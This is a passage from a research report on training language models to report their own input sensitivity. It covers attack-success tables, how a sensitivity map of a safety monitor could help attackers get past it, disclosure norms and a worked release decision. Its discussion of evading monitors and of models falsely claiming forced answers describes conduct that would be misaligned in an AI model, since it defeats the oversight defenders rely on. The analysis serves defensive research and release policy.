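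| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

All three methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary answers. After SFT, for example, Llama-3.1-8B claimed 79.5% of its ordinary answers, up from 39.9%, while the share of forced answers it claimed fell only from 19.2% to 16.4%. A defender wants the share of forced answers claimed to fall, because each one the model claims is an attack the defender misses. DPO did better on this measure in some models. It lowered the share from 42.0% to 23.5% in Gemma-3-27B, but raised it from 30.3% to 36.0% in Qwen3-8B.

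The improvement also didn't carry over to a differently worded question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Only three models had shown a clear gap on this question before training, and all three got worse.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.2 | 13.2 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −11.8 | −15.6 | −20.5 | −14.0 |

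The other six models started within about one point of zero and mostly stayed there. So the models probably learned to answer one particular question rather than to recognise forced answers in general.

Training also made most of the models easier to attack. The next table gives the attack success rate for forced openings, in per cent, as judged by two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The first number in each cell comes from the version with one billion parameters and the second from the version with eight billion.

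| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.8 / 61.6 | 55.8 / 67.1 | 57.5 / 67.5 | 57.7 / 66.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 / 58.4 | 60.1 / 64.7 | 60.1 / 64.4 | 58.4 / 64.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.7 / 64.0 | 66.6 / 69.9 | 66.1 / 68.8 | 68.0 / 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 / 62.5 | 56.5 / 65.8 | 58.7 / 67.3 | 53.1 / 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 / 61.3 | 61.6 / 67.3 | 61.1 / 65.8 | 61.0 / 67.8 |
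| Gemma-3-12B | 57.9 / 65.2 | 65.9 / 67.0 | 67.5 / 68.8 | 65.8 / 69.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.8 / 63.0 | 59.8 / 67.5 | 61.5 / 67.1 | 58.9 / 66.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39.6 / 46.1 | 66.8 / 69.3 | 68.2 / 69.5 | 66.4 / 69.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 / 67.0 | 63.5 / 67.1 | 60.6 / 66.1 | 61.3 / 68.0 |

According to the larger classifier, attack success rose in 26 of the 27 cases, by about 6 points on average for each method. Gemma-3-27B accounts for much of this, and without it the average rise is about 4 points. According to the smaller classifier, the rises were larger on average, but success fell in several cases, including all three for Llama-3.1-8B.

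These rises reflect a change in the models' robustness, their ability to resist an attack that needs no information from them. They don't show that self-knowledge informs attackers, because the attacker in this experiment never asked the model anything or saw its self-reports. The models also learned to say whether they had meant an answer, which is different from knowing which words of a prompt had produced it.

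Better self-knowledge may not be what makes the models easier to attack. Measured with the larger classifier, Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest improvements in recognition but became only 2 to 5 points easier to attack. Gemma-3-4B's gap never rose above zero, yet it became 5 to 6 points easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model uses the same weights to answer the follow-up question and to continue a forced opening, so training on the first task changes how it does the second. Training on the same conversations with an unrelated question at the end would help show whether the self-reports matter.

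If this explanation is right, developers might reduce the damage by adding a training penalty for changes to the model's first answer. Guo and colleagues used a similar penalty when they trained models to explain their refusals. Even if the explanation is wrong, developers who train a model to know its own sensitivity should test whether it becomes easier to attack, including when they never release its self-reports. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening potentially harmful outputs with an independent guardrail instead of relying on the model to report them.

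### What a map of a monitor would reveal

A sensitivity map of a monitor, such as an independent guardrail, could show a developer whether the monitor responds to harmful content or to incidental details like a formal tone or the name of a chemical with many ordinary uses. An attacker could use the same map to learn which parts of an input affect the monitor's verdict.

Publishing a map is riskiest when the monitor is poor. If the monitor's verdict depends on incidental details, the map shows an attacker a weakness that might otherwise have taken many queries to find. A good monitor's verdict depends on the words that state the harmful request, so its map mostly confirms what any reader would guess. However, the developer also most needs a map when the monitor is poor.

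A service that produces a map for any prompt would reveal much more than one published example, because an attacker could use it on every new attempt. A verdict of "allowed" or "blocked" conveys at most one bit of information per query, while a map that scores each of 40 tokens from 1 to 10 can convey up to 133. Much of that would be redundant or useless to an attacker, but some of it could show whether a failed attempt had come close to succeeding.

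Developers can keep such maps private and still use them to improve the monitor. Kim and colleagues advise keeping the small model behind CausalArmor secret or changing it regularly. They compare revealing it to revealing a safety classifier, because attackers could then prepare against it on their own computers. Secrecy only slows attackers down, since they can still learn something from each verdict and may be able to study a similar open model.

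Retraining a monitor makes an old map of it less accurate, but the monitor would have to change a lot for the map to become useless. In the invented example, an attacker needs 200 queries without a map and 33 with one. Suppose the same numbers apply to a monitor, and retraining makes half of the map's suggestions no better than random choices. The attacker then needs 57 queries, so the map still saves 143 queries, compared with 167 before retraining. Even if retraining spoils 90% of the suggestions, the attacker needs only 133. Retraining on nearly the same data might therefore achieve little, and switching to a different kind of monitor should work better.

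Using several monitors limits the damage if one map leaks. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of an attacker's attempts, and a map of it raises this to 60%. If that is the only monitor, the map reduces the average number of attempts needed from 10 to about 1.7. If each attempt also has to pass two other monitors, which each independently miss 10%, the map reduces the average from 1,000 to about 167. With maps of all three, the attacker would need only about 5 attempts on average, so the developer has to keep the maps separate from each other as well as private.

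Real monitors don't fail independently, especially if they are trained on similar examples. Monitors that check different things, such as the request, the answer and the agent's proposed action, are less likely to share a weakness. But each monitor also adds false alarms, so three that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests could together flag almost 3%.

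## Release norms for sensitivity tools

A company that makes a sensitivity map of its own monitor can keep the map private, but researchers who study input sensitivity usually want to publish. Some forms of publication would help an attacker much more than others.

### Types of release

| Release | Who gains access they lacked | Can the publisher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A paper describing a method | Teams with the skill to build the method and a model to run it on | No |
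| Working code | People who could run the method but not build it | No |
| A trained explainer for an open model | People who would rather not run the ablations and training themselves | No |
| An explanation feature on a closed model | Every customer, including those who see only text | Yes |
| A sensitivity map of one monitor | People who otherwise see only the monitor's verdicts | No, though retraining the monitor makes the map less accurate |

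The first three give attackers little they couldn't already get. Anyone with an open model's weights can measure its sensitivity directly. Most of the training runs by Guo and colleagues took less than a working day, so a group that published its code and data would achieve little by withholding the trained explainer. Withholding it would achieve more if the training had been expensive or had used data that outsiders can't collect.

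Attackers could also use an explainer for an open model as a surrogate for a closed one. But they can already take attention maps from open models, and in the TriageFuzz experiments the choice of open model made little difference.

An explanation feature on a closed model gives attackers the most new access, because outsiders could otherwise get the same information only by sending many queries. It is also the easiest release to reverse, since the provider can log questions, limit them or switch the feature off. A provider can therefore try a feature and watch how people use it, whereas an academic group has to decide before it publishes.

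### What researchers have published

Before publishing GCG in 2023, Zou and colleagues notified the companies whose closed models they had attacked. They then released the method and code in full, arguing that the attack was simple, that similar methods had appeared before, and that any determined team would find it. Early notice gave the companies a chance to block the suffixes in the paper, but anyone with the code could make new ones. Later experiments support the claim that others would have found a similar attack, since random search does almost as well as GCG without using gradients.

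Li and colleagues also published their code. In their impact statement, they expect self-explanations to help people debug and red-team models, and to make explanations available to non-experts. They warn that people may rely too heavily on models' descriptions of themselves, and that models with better self-understanding may become better at deception. They don't mention prompt attacks, although red-teamers look for the same weaknesses as attackers.

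The omission did little harm in that paper, because a jailbreaker would learn almost nothing from an explainer that predicts the effect of an exam hint. The same omission would be harder to excuse in work that trains models to explain their refusals.

Some groups have released less. Nasr and colleagues, for example, had not released the code for their evolutionary search, so Chen, Zhang and Tramèr had to reconstruct it. An attacker could have done the same, and wouldn't have needed an exact copy. Withholding code may therefore slow academic comparisons more than it slows attacks.

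Attack papers can also present efficiency as a benefit to defenders. Chen and colleagues, for example, argue that wasted queries hinder thorough safety testing as well as attacks. This argument applies to any attack that needs fewer queries, so it can't settle whether to release a particular one.

### Limits on token probabilities

Providers have sometimes restricted information about a model's outputs for security reasons. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only queries to the public service. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

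The attack combined token probabilities with an option that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Restricting that combination protects the model's weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from measuring sensitivity, which requires only the probabilities. Withholding the probabilities would raise the cost of measurement, about tenfold in the invented example.

Hiding log-probabilities offers less protection when a model can answer questions about its own behaviour. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues asked target models to compare two prompts, the answers guided their search about as well as log-probabilities did. A provider that hides probabilities for security reasons should therefore consider how much of the same information an explanation feature would reveal.

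### Channels for reporting flaws

In software security, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor, allows an agreed time for a fix and then publishes, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending it to AI flaws, which it defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Because people may disagree about what counts as a flaw, the proposal included an adjudication process.

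In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, is designed to meet that standard. Transluce is a non-profit research institute where several of the researchers behind the exam-hint experiments work. It generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities first, and publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. Universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, can count as security vulnerabilities. Transluce decides case by case how to disclose most other problems with a model's behaviour.

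A researcher without such a policy may not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

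The researchers then built a reporting tool that has six required questions and can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. It accepts every kind of flaw, as Longpre and others had proposed in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, so the tool doesn't store the reports.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what the main developers accepted in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these developers.

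| Developer | Jailbreaks it accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The researcher must be accepted onto a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Those involving the same weapons | The same |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone may report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is agreed |
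| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | None through their vulnerability programmes | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the non-disclosure agreements can silence researchers indefinitely, even after a fix. They would still let the agreements cover the full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. A similar split would suit sensitivity research. A group could publish its method and the number of queries it saved while keeping the maps of refused prompts private.

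They also want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, tell every affected company at the same time and set a limited waiting period. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities.

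All these arrangements cover how to report flaws, but none covers when to release a sensitivity tool for finding them. If a researcher uses such a tool to find that one harmless phrase switches off a model's refusals, they can report the phrase to the developer, but the developer can't patch the tool.

### The comparison with cryptography

In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

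A day earlier, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser had argued that discoveries should be disclosed carefully but research should not slow down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that people may need time to respond before a dangerous discovery becomes public. But she argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Like the two AI companies, Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

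Her distinction between research and disclosure also applies to sensitivity tools. A developer can study which words control a model's refusals without publishing the findings.

The comparison fails when it comes to repairs. The cryptographic weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, so organisations can move to those. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Secrecy can protect people until the move is complete. A prompt weakness often has no complete patch, because a model has to respond to the words in its prompt to be useful. If a developer has 60 days' notice and blocks half of the attacks that a tool makes possible, the wait only postpones the other half until day 61.

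Google thinks fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be right, since blocking a known class is easier than removing whatever made the model vulnerable to it.

Some fixes may also be slow only because a developer hasn't adopted defences that already exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard consisting only of safeguards other developers already use. If a model lacks them, a waiting period could help a lot by giving its developer time to add them.

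Transluce's policy treats a weakness as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible technical fix exists. It also lets the institute withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

The comparison with cryptography also fails because a sensitivity map describes one model's response to one prompt, and it becomes less accurate when the developer retrains the model. A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic scheme is permanent and affects everyone who uses the scheme. A leaked map should therefore do less lasting damage than a leaked cryptographic attack. But a tool that makes new maps stays useful as long as it works on new models.

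Waiting periods are getting shorter even where fixes exist. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others, in response to the use of AI to find them. If others are likely to find the same vulnerability soon, a long delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Delaying the release of a sensitivity tool that a small team could rebuild in a week has the same effect.

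### Arguments for openness and restriction

People outside the large companies need sensitivity tools to check those companies' claims. An auditor who suspects that a model gives worse legal advice to people with certain names can test this much faster if the model accurately reports which words affected its answer. Defences against prompt injection also use sensitivity, and other researchers can't test them properly without the code.

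Developers' usage policies also deter auditors more than attackers. Measuring a closed model's refusals means sending it many harmful requests, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs breaks these policies. A researcher who follows the rules may therefore skip the measurement, while an attacker who is banned can open another account. An official explanation feature, or formal protection for researchers who act in good faith, would reduce this disadvantage.

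Supporters of openness can add that attackers already have substitutes. Random search, skilled people and language models that rewrite prompts all succeed against many targets without sensitivity information. This argument is weakest for the best-defended models, such as the two that resisted every candidate Timm and colleagues tried. Nobody has shown that a sensitivity map would work against those models, but it would be unwise to assume that it wouldn't just because attacks on weaker models don't need one.

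One argument for restricting release is that people could easily reuse a tool. Once a developer has trained a model to explain itself, each further explanation takes one query, which a beginner can make as easily as an expert. However, even with a perfect explanation, an attacker must still find replacement text that works, and an explanation of one prompt may not hold for the next.

Closed models are a better reason for caution, but mainly for their providers, who have deliberately kept internal information from the public and could reveal it through explanation features. The concern hardly applies to academics who publish a method, since they can't give anyone access to a closed model's internals.

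Slow fixes can be a reason to restrict a sensitivity tool or to publish it. If developers can't repair a weakness for years, publishing the tool exposes their users for that long. But secrecy would have to last just as long, and it would fail as soon as another group rebuilt the tool. Restriction makes most sense when rebuilding is difficult, as it is for a sensitivity map that requires a company's private weights.

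Supporters of openness and supporters of restriction disagree less than they seem to, because most arguments for openness concern methods, code and tools for open models, while the better arguments for restriction concern explanation features on closed models and maps of monitors' input sensitivity. A policy could reasonably favour publishing the first group and require tests before releasing the second.

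### A worked release decision

Suppose a company has trained a closed model to name the words in a prompt that most affected its response, and wants to offer this feature to every customer.

The company should first run the same attacks before and after the training to check whether the training made the model easier to attack, as it did for most of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained. If the new version is clearly easier to attack, withholding the feature won't help, and the company has to repair the model or go back to the old one.

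The next test measures what the feature would add for an attacker. The company runs one attack in four versions, with the same goals and the same model rewriting the prompts. Only the way of choosing which phrases to rewrite changes:

1. The rewriting model chooses them by reading the request.
2. An open surrogate's sensitivity map chooses them.
3. The target's self-report chooses them.
4. A map that the company has measured by ablation, using the target's own probabilities, chooses them.

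The important comparison is between the second and third versions, because attackers can already make a surrogate's map. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses a similar baseline, measuring an attacker's gain against the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have scored highly in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

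The fourth version estimates how much effort a more accurate self-report could save an attacker. If even the measured sensitivity map saves little, the company has less reason to worry about more accurate self-reports from later models.

The company should count the queries used for self-reports and failed goals, but it can leave out those used to make the measured map, because attackers couldn't make that map. The table gives three invented sets of results in queries per success.

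| Result | Reading only | Surrogate's map | Self-report | Measured map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| B | 400 | 300 | 60 | 50 |
| C | No success in 10,000 queries | No success in 10,000 queries | 900 | 700 |

**Result A favours publication.** The self-report saves attackers 13 queries per success compared with reading, but only 3 compared with a map they can already make. At the earlier price of 5 cents per query, which includes the risk of losing an account, those 3 queries cost 15 cents.

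With 100 successes for each version, the standard error of this saving would be about 4 queries, so the true saving could plausibly be zero or as high as 11. The company would need more than 700 successes per version to distinguish a saving of 3 from zero. It could instead decide in advance the largest saving it would accept. 100 successes per version are enough to test against a limit of 15 queries.

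**Result B favours gated access.** The self-report saves the attacker 240 queries, or $12, per success, and $9.60 of that is the expected cost of lost accounts. If each query carries a 1 in 500 chance of a ban, an attacker has a 55% chance of sending 300 queries without being banned and an 89% chance of sending 60. The company could give the full feature to approved auditors and researchers, and let other customers use it only on prompts that the model answers. It should test this restriction too, because an attacker might learn what a refusal depends on by asking about a similar prompt that the model answers.

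**After result C, delay makes sense if a fix is on the way.** The feature may enable attacks that had not worked before. The company can't be certain, because a version with no success in 10,000 queries could still have a true success rate of about 1 in 3,300. If the company can block the new attacks within a few months, it should wait, test the fix by repeating the experiment, and warn other developers whose models are also affected. If it expects no fix, a delay would only postpone the problem, so it should limit the feature to approved users or not release it. Anthropic's draft scale similarly allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix.

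The company also has to measure the benefit. Self-reports could help auditors more than attackers, because auditors mostly ask about ordinary answers, and the limited evidence suggests that maps transfer less well between models for those than for plain harmful requests. But if self-reports save attackers little work compared with a surrogate's map, the same might be true for auditors, and the feature would then be of little use to anyone. The company could test this by planting a known bias in a copy of the model and timing how long auditors take to find it with self-reports and with a surrogate's map.

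An academic group that wants to release an explainer for an open model can run the same experiment, with a closed model as the target and the explainer as a second surrogate. Because the group can't withdraw the explainer after release, it should set a stricter limit on how much the tool may reduce an attacker's effort than a company that can switch a feature off.

The company should repeat the test when better open models or attacks appear. If a new surrogate reduces the 300 queries in result B to 65, the self-report saves an attacker only 5 queries, and the company can offer the feature to more people.
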